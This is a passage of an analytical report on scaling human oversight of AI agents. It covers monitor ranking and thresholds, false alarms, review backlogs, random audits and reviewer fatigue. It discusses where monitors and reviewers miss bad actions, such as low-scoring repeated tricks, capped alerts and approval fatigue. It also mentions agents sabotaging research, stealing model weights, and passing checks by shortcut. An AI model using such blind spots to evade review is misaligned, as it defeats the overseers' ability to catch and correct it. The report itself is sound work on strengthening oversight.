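When volume grows a thousandfold, the chance that a given bad action reaches a reviewer falls by a factor of 1,000 with random audits, about 135 with the weaker monitor and 5 with the stronger one. The stronger monitor is 19 times as likely as random selection to send the action to a reviewer at the lowest volume, and about 3,800 times as likely at the highest. But even with the stronger monitor, the chance that a single grave act reaches a reviewer falls from 91% to 18%. Keeping it at 91% would require the gap to widen from 3 to 5.2 standard deviations. Multiplying any of these chances by the hit rate d gives the chance that a reviewer both sees the act and recognises it.

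Review works better if the misbehaviour rate stays the same as deployment grows. The expected number of bad actions in a random audit then stays constant. With ranking, it rises, because there are more bad actions and the monitor ranks the most blatant ones highest. If 0.01% of actions are bad, the following numbers of bad actions reach a reviewer on an average day.

| Actions a day (N) | Bad actions | Random audits | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
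|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 37 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 160 |

Under ranking, then, neither the audited fraction nor the number of audits alone determines the catch probability. Even with the weaker monitor, the team's daily chance of seeing at least one bad action rises from 25% at the lowest volume to about 85% at the highest, whereas with random audits it stays just under 5% at every volume.

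That 85% depends on the scores of different bad actions being independent. If copies of one model all repeat a trick that the monitor scores low, the chance of catching at least one bad action is hardly higher with a thousand of them than with one.

Real scores may not follow a normal distribution either, and the assumption is least reliable in the far tail. If agents routinely delete old servers, for example, a few hundred harmless deletions could fill the top of the ranking every day. Reviewers would then see almost nothing else, even if the monitor had a respectable average gap.

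### A fixed threshold and the saturation volume

Many monitors don't rank actions but raise an alarm whenever a score passes a set threshold. Suppose that a monitor flags 80% of bad actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. At 10,000 actions a day it raises about 10 false alarms, and the team has 470 audits left for other work. False alarms alone fill the team's day at the saturation volume, which is

n / false alarm rate = 480 / 0.001 = 480,000 actions a day

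The monitor's hit rate does not appear in this formula, so raising it from 80% to 95% would leave the saturation volume at 480,000. Halving the false alarm rate would double the saturation volume.

Beyond saturation, the share of bad actions that get a review depends on which alarms the reviewers open. If they open them in random order, they reach 48% of the alarms at 1 million actions a day, so 38% of bad actions get a review. At 10 million actions a day, the share is 3.8%. It falls in proportion to the audited fraction, as with random audits, but remains 800 times higher (the 80% divided by the 0.1%).

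Reviewers could instead open the highest-scoring alarms first. If the scores are normally distributed, a monitor with these two rates has a gap of about 3.9, and ranking the alarms gives much better results from the same scores.

| Actions a day (N) | False alarms a day | Bad actions reviewed, alarms in random order | Bad actions reviewed, top 480 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 80% | 99% |
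| 100,000 | 100 | 80% | 91% |
| 480,000 | 480 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 38% | 74% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 3.8% | 51% |

Ranking also does better below saturation, because the team uses its spare hours to read actions just under the threshold. A company that reduces its monitor's output to "alarm" or "no alarm" loses the information it needs to rank actions, which matters most once volume has passed saturation.

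A second monitor can recheck the alarms before people review them. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones, the saturation volume rises twentyfold to 9.6 million, and the combined hit rate falls from 80% to 72%. OpenAI already uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what a slower reasoning model assesses, according to its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. Anthropic has tested classifiers that reuse the main model's internal representations, so scoring every output takes less compute. The twentyfold gain assumes that the second monitor can recognise the harmless actions that the first wrongly flagged, but two similar AI models may well make the same mistakes.

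### Why most alarms are false

A false alarm rate of 0.1% means that one harmless action in a thousand sets off an alarm. Because harmless actions vastly outnumber bad ones, far more than one alarm in a thousand can be false. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

Computer security met the problem long before AI agents did. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000, imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily, and each affects 10 records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, of which 2 are intrusions. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

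P(bad given an alarm) = rh / (rh + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of events that are bad, h is the detector's hit rate and f is its false alarm rate. With r at 2 in 100,000 and a perfect hit rate, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that about two-thirds of alarms are real. Lowering the hit rate to 70% only brings this down to 58%. But raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 brings it down to about 2%, with 100 false alarms a day for at most 2 real ones. Axelsson concluded that the limit on a detector's usefulness is its ability to suppress false alarms, more than its ability to recognise intrusions.

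By the same calculation, the share of the example team's alarms that are real falls as volume grows if the number of bad actions stays the same. If there are 10 bad actions a day at every volume, the monitor with the fixed threshold flags 8 of them. At the lowest volume it also raises 10 false alarms, so 44% of alarms are real. That share falls to 7.4% at 100,000 actions a day, 0.8% at 1 million and 0.08% at 10 million. If bad actions grow in proportion to volume, the share stays the same. Axelsson expected it to fall for computer networks, because faster machines would produce more log data and intrusions probably would not increase as quickly.

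Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the imagined office could tolerate. Those systems are long obsolete, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *Toxicity Detection for Free*, a paper on screening user requests to language models, reports that leading toxicity detectors still catch few cases when the false alarm rate has to be low, which is a serious drawback where toxic requests are rare.

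### Backlogs, caps and automatic closure

Banks and payment companies have already faced growth like the example team's, because the law requires them to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. Software raises the alerts, and people investigate them. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025) is a settlement in which the payments company Block paid New York's financial regulator a $40 million penalty. It reports that the backlog of alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020 as Block's Cash App gained customers. The regulator blamed this partly on Block's failure to predict how customer growth would affect alert volumes and staffing, and partly on new monitoring tools that raised more alerts. From early 2021 to September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days after an alert to begin a case investigation, and 129 days after the alert to file a report.

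The example team would need 352 days to clear a backlog this size, even if no new alarms arrived. With the fixed-threshold monitor at 1 million actions a day, the team would fall behind by 520 alarms every day. If it reviewed alarms in order of arrival, one raised after a month would wait another month for a reviewer. The team would eventually open every alarm, but for something like a theft of model weights, a review a month later is nearly useless.

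Another response is to limit the number of alarms to what the staff can handle. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its system generated. According to the Justice Department, the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 32 investigators. The department also alleged in its complaint that some employees knew from internal tests that the bank was failing to report large numbers of suspicious transactions. FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million.

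A team that reads only the top 480 scores is also capping its alerts. Any fixed team has to do this once there are more alerts than it can review, and it is better than reviewing them in random order or letting the queue grow. The danger is that a capped system seems to work well to the people running it, because they finish their list every day. A company that caps its alerts therefore has to keep measuring what falls below the cap and act on what it finds. U.S. Bank had evidence of what it was missing and, by the regulators' account, kept the caps for years.

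Closing alerts automatically can hide the same problem. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes a US bank regulator's order against a bank whose payment processing had outgrown its controls. An automated triage system closed a very high percentage of alerts, including some that the bank should have escalated. The equivalent at an AI company is a second monitor that dismisses alerts when nobody checks a sample of those it dismissed.

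Corporate security teams seem to be under similar pressure. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 214 experts, which found that nearly half of large firms close or shelve reports of possible security holes without confirming them, while their backlogs grow. The survey relies on what people say about their own workplaces, so it is weaker evidence than a regulator's examination of the records.

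### Why average accuracy says little about the tail

Developers often summarise a monitor's accuracy with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots its hit rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless monitor has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. If the scores for bad and harmless actions are normally distributed with equal spread, a gap of 1 standard deviation between their means gives an AUC of 0.76, and a gap of 3 gives 0.98.

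AUC averages a monitor's detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The example team only uses the part of the curve below 4.8%, or below 0.0048% at the highest volume, and two monitors with the same AUC can differ completely there. Suppose monitors A and B both have an AUC of 0.98. Monitor A scores 98% of bad actions above every harmless action and the remaining 2% below every harmless action. Monitor B gives every bad action the same score, which 2% of harmless actions exceed. With monitor A, 98% of bad actions reach a reviewer at any volume in the table, provided there are fewer than 480 bad actions. With monitor B, all bad actions reach a reviewer at 10,000 actions a day, and none do at 100,000 or more.

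Test results can also mislead when the test contains far more bad cases than real use does. Developers often design tests this way because a realistic mixture would contain almost no bad cases. If half the test cases are bad, 99.9% of the alarms from the monitor with the fixed threshold are real, but in a deployment where one action in 100,000 is bad, fewer than 1% are. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which AI judges look for failures in conversations, with problem cases deliberately more common than in real use. The test is a fair way to compare judges, and more capable models did better on it, but its scores can't show what share of alarms would be real in production.

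Measuring the relevant tail requires two kinds of data. The first is the monitor's scores on a full day of real actions. These are easy to collect because the cut-off is the 480th-highest score, so nobody has to label the actions. A small test set can't replace them, because 10,000 harmless actions would include, on average, only about half an action scoring above the cut-off that applies at 10 million actions. The scores also have to come from current work. Axelsson suspected that detectors in a large US military test had looked better than they were because the harmless traffic had not varied between training and testing.

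The other kind of data is a set of realistic bad actions that the developers did not use to build the monitor. The company runs the monitor on them and counts how many score above the cut-off. If 18 out of 100 do, the true share is probably between 11% and 27%. With only 10 test cases, the range would be too wide to be much use. The company should also report each kind of misbehaviour separately, since an overall figure of 50% could mean that the monitor catches every attempted theft and no sabotage.

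Even rare labelling errors matter when people look only at the highest-scoring actions. If one label in 10,000 wrongly marks a bad action as harmless, a set of 10 million actions labelled harmless contains up to 1,000 bad ones, and these could make up many of the 480 highest-scoring actions. A good monitor would then appear to be raising false alarms. Even careful people disagree about labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which tests monitors that read a model's internal activity and need little compute, human annotators agreed with one another only 77.6% of the time about which conversations were high-stakes. People should therefore re-examine the highest-scoring "harmless" cases before the company counts them against the monitor.

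### Keeping some audits random

If reviewers read only the actions that the monitor ranks highest, they miss any misbehaviour that it scores low. When they find nothing in a month, the agents may have behaved well or the monitor may have missed what they did. Developers build monitors around failures they already know about, and new models fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then used what it had learned to build new tests and better monitoring.

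Using 120 of 480 daily audits for random checks only slightly lowers the chance that a bad action reaches a reviewer, because the last audits in a ranked list add little. At 1 million actions a day, with a gap of 3, auditing the top 480 scores gives a single bad action a 38% chance of reaching a reviewer, and auditing only the top 360 gives it a 35% chance. At 10 million actions a day, the chances are 18% and 17%.

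One reasonable way to use them is to spend 60 on actions that scored fairly high but fell below the cutoff, and 60 on everything else. The table shows what each set of 60 would find at 1 million actions a day if 100 of those actions are bad and the gap is 3.

| Audits | Drawn from | Bad actions in this group | Bad actions audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | the 360 highest scores | 34 | 34 a day |
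| 60, at random | the rest of the top 1% (9,640 actions) | 41 | about 1 every 4 days |
| 60, at random | the other 99% (990,000 actions) | 25 | about 1 every 2 years |

The 360 ranked audits produce nearly all the catches. They say nothing about how much the monitor misses.

The team uses the 60 daily audits in the middle group to estimate how many bad actions fall just below the cut-off. Each audit represents about 161 actions. If the team finds 8 bad actions in 1,800 such audits over 30 days, the group contains an estimated 43 bad actions a day, with a 95% range of roughly 18 to 84. Even the low end of that range is about half the number of bad actions above the cut-off, which is a strong argument for a better monitor or more reviewers.

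The last 60 audits each day are unlikely to catch a rare act, but they can reveal a common failure that the monitor does not register at all. If 0.1% of actions involve such a failure, these audits have an 83% chance of including at least one in 30 days. If they find none, the upper bound from the rule of three is still 0.17%, or about 1,650 bad actions a day. That result would rule out much higher rates, but it would not show that the monitor misses very little.

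The figures of 360, 60 and 60 are a judgement. A company that has just deployed a new monitor, or a new kind of agent, should make many more audits random until it knows what the monitor misses. At 10,000 actions a day, the monitor with the fixed threshold leaves the team 470 audits, and most of those could be random. A company that has tested its monitor thoroughly and fears one particular act might reduce the random audits to a few dozen. It should not reduce them to zero, because an agent whose behaviour scores low would then never be reviewed.

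Responding to alarms tends to crowd out random audits. Security teams have a similar practice called "hunting", or searching for intruders without waiting for an alarm. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* that teams spend most of their time sorting alerts and gathering data by hand, which leaves little for hunting. Yet hunting does produce useful evidence. Cyberrey's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* (2026) summarises a 2026 survey with 444 responses, in which 63% named evidence from hunting among the most common triggers for a response, compared with 86% for alerts from individual devices. A team that wants to keep doing random audits in busy weeks has to reserve the hours in advance.

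### Finding rare failures with few labels

Improving a monitor takes examples of bad actions, and random audits supply very few. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a study of how later policy documents change earlier ones, shows how slowly random sampling can turn up rare cases. Its first round of labelling covered 300 pairs of documents drawn at random within groups. This yielded 155 consistent pairs and 104 unrelated ones, but only 6 in which the later document restricted the earlier one and none in which it contradicted it. The researchers then searched specifically for the missing types in further rounds.

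An AI company can search in the same way once it has a few examples of bad actions. If 0.01% of actions are bad, finding 50 bad ones through random audits would take about 500,000 audits, or nearly three years of the example team's time. If a search produces a pool in which 5% of actions are bad, finding 50 would take about 1,000 audits, or about two days.

OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is a recent method for this kind of search. OpenAI describes it as combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts get similar numbers. A logistic classifier is a very simple model that turns an embedding into a probability. It needs few examples and uses very little compute, even on millions of texts. A reasoning model is slower and uses more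 compute, but it can judge difficult cases.

A search built from these parts could work as follows:

1. Reviewers or a reasoning model label a small batch of actions, including any known bad ones.
2. The company trains a logistic classifier on the embeddings of the labelled actions.
3. The classifier scores the whole log, and the company draws a new batch mainly from the high scores.
4. The reasoning model judges the new batch, people check some of its judgements, and the cycle repeats with the extra labels.

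Each round should raise the share of bad actions in the batch. People have fewer actions to label because the classifier can skip most of the log. But the search starts from known examples, so it may never find a failure that has nothing in common with them. The company still needs random audits to find new examples to search from.

Reviewers can also start from signals in the log. Sheahan had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then asked whether the model had done something to cause it. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour in such conversations. That is much less than the factor of 800 for the monitor with the fixed threshold, but the judges did not need a list of failures to look for, and they found some problems that users had apparently not noticed. The method would help less with agents that work for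 hours without a user present.

Before deployment, developers can also run the model as often as they like and alter how they sample its answers so that rare failures appear more often. *Output Scouting* (2024) asked a small open model whether to ignore a court summons. Ordinary sampling produced 6 catastrophic answers in 1,000, and altered sampling found more. These answers are useful for testing a monitor, but they don't show how often users would receive them.

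*Predicting Rare LLM Failures* estimates that frequency without waiting for the failure to occur. It takes a model that almost never complies with a harmful request and a version with its refusals removed, which often does, and blends their outputs in varying proportions. As the normal model's share increases, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line, so the researchers can measure the rate where failures are common and extend the line to where they are rare. Jones and colleagues also extended a line beyond their data, but they varied the number of queries instead of the blend of models. A company can use either method to predict which known failures to expect at a thousand times the test volume, but not to discover failures that nobody thought to test for.

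The company should keep labels from a targeted search separate from those of the random sample. If 5% of the actions in a searched batch are bad, the company can't use that figure to estimate the rate across the deployment unless it knows each action's chance of selection and weights the actions accordingly. Mixing the two sets would make the agents look far worse than they are. It would also make the monitor look better than it is, because the search is more likely to find misbehaviour that resembles known cases.

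## How well reviewers judge when there is more to review

The calculations so far treat the hit rate d as fixed, but it depends on how long reviewers spend reading each action and how often they come across a bad one. Growth can reduce both, because a busy team is tempted to read faster, and bad actions become a smaller share of the total if only harmless ones increase.

### How long to spend on each action

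A team with H hours can do n = H / (time per audit) audits, so it can do more only by spending less time on each. The example team has 120 hours a day. Suppose that a reviewer needs 2 minutes to open a transcript and find out what the agent was supposed to do, then reads for t minutes and recognises a bad action with probability

d = 1 − exp(−t/10)

In random audits, the number of bad actions that the team recognises is proportional to n × d, so the best reading time maximises d / (t + 2). The maximum is where exp(t/10) = 1.2 + t/10, which gives t ≈ 5.7 minutes and a hit rate of only 44%. If reviewers read for longer, they would recognise a larger share of the bad actions they open, but they would open fewer actions and recognise fewer bad ones in total.

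The answer changes if a monitor chooses what people read. The last column of this table is for the monitor with a gap of 3 at 1 million actions a day, where reviewers read the highest-scoring actions first.

| Minutes per audit, including set-up | Audits a day (n) | Hit rate (d) | Equivalent perfect audits (nd) | Chance of catching a given bad action, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,800 | 18% | 326 | 10% |
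| 7.7 | 933 | 44% | 406 | 20% |
| 15 | 480 | 73% | 349 | 28% |
| 25 | 288 | 90% | 259 | 30% |
| 60 | 120 | 99.7% | 120 | 25% |

With random audits, each action is equally likely to be bad, so a team benefits from working faster. If the team instead works down a list ranked by suspicion score, the extra actions it reaches by working faster are less suspicious, and the best audit length is about 25 minutes. This assumes that a high score doesn't make a bad action easier for a person to recognise.

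Even for random audits, 5.7 minutes may be too short if the company has to act on the verdict, because a quick read may leave the reviewer with only a suspicion. If reviewers wrongly suspect 2% of harmless actions, 933 audits produce about 19 false suspicions a day. If a colleague needs an hour to clear each one, clearing them all takes about 19 of the team's 120 hours.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. Under it, reviewers have some chance of success from the first minute, but someone who doesn't yet understand the task can't tell sabotage from ordinary work. If reviewers can't detect anything in the first 5 minutes and the same curve starts after that, the best reading time rises to about 15 minutes and the hit rate to 63%. A company can measure its own curve by giving reviewers the same known cases with different time limits.

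### Why people miss what they rarely see

Airport screeners and radiologists also look for things that are rarely there. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

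Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed as many as 30% of the cancers during normal screening, and a much smaller share of the same cancers in the session.

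When targets are rare, people could miss more of them because they become worse at telling targets from harmless items (lower sensitivity) or because they want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards a stricter criterion, of 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because the less precise studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias. In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of items were targets, and few went below 1%, so a rate of one bad action in 10,000 is well outside the range they tested.

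*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which low prevalence did not increase misses, even among novices. Its authors suggest that the task may have been too easy. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering rather than to the stricter criterion. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and often asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of low prevalence. If they are right, a team should worry more about boredom than about how reviewers weigh evidence.

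Feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks start to count more borderline items as targets. People who review AI transcripts seldom learn whether one they passed contained misbehaviour, so they may be less prone to the low-prevalence effect than laboratory volunteers, and more prone to calling harmless actions bad. Feedback that stresses misses pushes people towards reporting more, and a review team can provide it honestly by showing reviewers the bad actions they passed.

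### Planted cases and second readers

Several plausible remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them, such as making people wait before they answer or using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at. The effect disappeared when people had to pick the item most like the target instead of saying whether there was a target, but it came back when they then had to decide whether that item really was a target.

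A review team could still use the first step by having each of its 20 reviewers name the most suspicious transcript they read that day. A second group would still have to make a yes-or-no decision on each of those 20 transcripts, but bad actions should be much more common among them than in the original 480.

Becker and colleagues also tested planted targets, which make targets seem more common. In one experiment, 32 students searched for two kinds of target, and adding planted targets raised the hit rate on real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant rise in false alarms. The main limitation appeared in another experiment, where planting only one kind of target did not make people better at finding the other kind. A company that plants only attempted thefts of model weights should therefore not expect its reviewers to become better at noticing research sabotage.

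Other evidence on planted cases is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues had tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

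Planting 24 cases a day, however, takes up only 5% of the team's audits. The hit rate on real cases then has to rise from 50% to just 52.6% to make up for the lost audits.

Adding a second reader takes far more time. Under the curve used earlier, two people reading independently for t minutes each will together find exactly as much as one person reading for 2t minutes, and the second reader needs another 2 minutes of set-up. Double reading is therefore worthwhile only if the second person notices things that the first would have missed even with more time.

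### Long watches and long transcripts

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a signal that seldom comes. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on it to Mackworth's 1948 laboratory studies, in which people detected fewer signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

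Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some experiments found that sensitivity fell, and others found only that people applied a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop paying attention for a while, which can look like a mixture of the two.

These experiments are more like live monitoring of an agent than like audits. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance tasks use fleeting signals, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A transcript stays in view too, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can reread the page. Each new transcript also brings an interruption. Breaks probably help reviewers, but a team that rests for 10 minutes of every hour needs its hit rate to rise by a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%, to catch as much misbehaviour as it would without breaks.

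The stricter criterion seems more likely to carry over to transcript review, because it concerns what people conclude from doubtful evidence, which is common in transcripts. The size of the effect may not carry over, because volunteers judge hundreds of images in a session and look for a shape they know, while a reviewer judges 24 transcripts a day and looks for misbehaviour that can take many forms.

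### Experiments with people who check AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the checks participants could run. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality, but participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which audits need rechecking.

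Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the idea that reading for longer helps people catch defects but doesn't prove it, since those who found a defect also needed time to fix it. Skill also mattered, with beginners resolving 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six people in the first group and seven in the second. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The skill gap is a reason not to rotate reviewers so widely that they end up judging work they don't understand.

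A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven defects is a very small sample, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference in how often participants caught defects before and after a visible failure.

Better summaries seem to save time more reliably than they improve judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Their 12 participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with this interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary record. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, too small a difference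 to mean much with 12 people. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

### Approval fatigue

Many people review agents by approving actions beforehand. These approvals are not audits in the sense used here, but they show that people who face a long series of similar decisions can stop paying close attention to what they approve, an effect called "approval fatigue".

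In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. For example, an agent might ask to send an approved auditor a file containing raw invoices when the user had allowed only totals. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

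| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers who had more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests. It is uncertain whether the organised summary worked better than the log, with a plausible range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The summary also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of violations, and reviewers can't learn about the rest from a summary. Since half the requests were unsafe, volunteers had far more reason to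 be suspicious than people at work do.

Asking people to review fewer actions did not make them more careful in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group first set rules for when the agent should ask, which cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less. They had mostly told the agent to ask, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. In a third group, a model filtered out eight harmless requests and left ten, including all seven excessive ones. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, even though a higher share of the requests they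 saw were excessive. The exercise took only a few minutes, so it could not show much about fatigue over a working day.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a simulation based on the assumption that people grow more likely to approve with each request. Reducing the number of requests helped only if the important ones remained. Asking too often also causes problems in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

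People who often approve an agent's actions are not always careless, and they do not always trust the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company should therefore not count a long run of approvals as evidence that its agents behave well.

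### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on agents practise the work less, so they become worse at judging it. Tired people also approve fluent, confident accounts too readily. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve instead of work that is right.

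This position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, and full-time reviewers might fare better or worse. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that users have to authorise and keep track of an agent's actions. That is a good reason to expect the task to be harder, but it doesn't show that reviewers' skills decline over time. A company could check by testing the same reviewers on comparable cases every few months.

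Their remedies include breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice at the underlying work without AI. Practice seems especially sensible because programming skill mattered so much in the experiment with silent defects. But it takes time away from audits, so a company should check whether it raises the hit rate.

For *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked.

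A second case involved a mismatch between two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. An agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible graph. The laboratory's lead researcher used simple checks to catch these errors, such as whether the traces for a walking fly's left and right legs alternated. Such a check takes seconds, but thinking of it requires knowing how flies walk.

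Passi and Singh also cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading that log would take 30 minutes, twice as long as the example team's whole audit. These cases show how errors can escape a quick review, but they come from one laboratory and can't show how often that happens. Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so the two works are not independent.

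### What a falling hit rate does to the example team

In the baggage experiment, volunteers' hit rate fell by 23 percentage points as prevalence dropped from 50% to 1%, or about 14 points for each tenfold drop. This is a rough guide to how much the hit rate might fall in transcript review. Nobody has measured the figure for transcripts, so the 10 points used below are an assumption.

Suppose that the example team's reviewers recognise 73% of bad actions when a tenth of what they read is bad, and 10 percentage points fewer for each tenfold drop in that share. The share depends on which transcripts reviewers open, so a good monitor helps by raising it. The table shows the chance of catching at least one bad action in a day, for random audits when there are 100 bad actions a day and for the monitor with a gap of 3 when there is one.

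| Actions a day (N) | Random audits, d stays at 73% | Random audits, d falls | Monitor, d stays at 73% | Monitor, d falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 97% | 95% | 66% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 22% | 48% | 36% |
| 1 million | 3.4% | 2.0% | 28% | 20% |
| 10 million | 0.35% | 0.16% | 13% | 9% |

With random audits, the hit rate drops from 63% at the lowest volume to 33% at the highest. This roughly halves a catch probability that the growth in volume has already cut by a factor of several hundred. If the misbehaviour rate stayed the same as volume grew, the hit rate would not fall for this reason. The figures for the highest volumes are the least certain because they extrapolate laboratory results to prevalences far below those researchers have usually tested.

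With the monitor, whether better reviewing or a better monitor would help more depends on volume. At 10,000 actions a day, the single bad action usually reaches a reviewer, and most of the risk is that the reviewer misses it. Planting 24 bad cases a day would make about 5% of the reviewed transcripts bad. If reviewers became as alert to the real case as to the planted ones, the chance of a catch would rise from 51% to about 63%. At 10 million actions a day, even perfect reviewers would catch the bad action on only 18% of days, so a better monitor would help more.

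## Testing the whole review chain, and what companies report

As volume grows, the example team's weak point moves from its reviewers to its monitor. A real company can't find its own weak point until it tests its system on known bad actions. The test has to cover every step from the agent's log to the reviewer's verdict, because a bad action lost at any step goes uncaught.

### Three shares multiplied together

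A company catches a bad action only if the action occurs in traffic that it monitors, survives every automated filter on the way to a person, and looks bad to that person. For a single bad action, the catch probability is therefore

P(catch) = c × s × d

where c is the share of bad actions that occur in monitored traffic, s is the share of those that survive the filters and reach a person, and d is the hit rate on the cases that reviewers receive. If the shares are 95%, 80% and 70%, the catch probability is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.53. Each figure sounds respectable alone, but the company misses nearly half of its bad actions.

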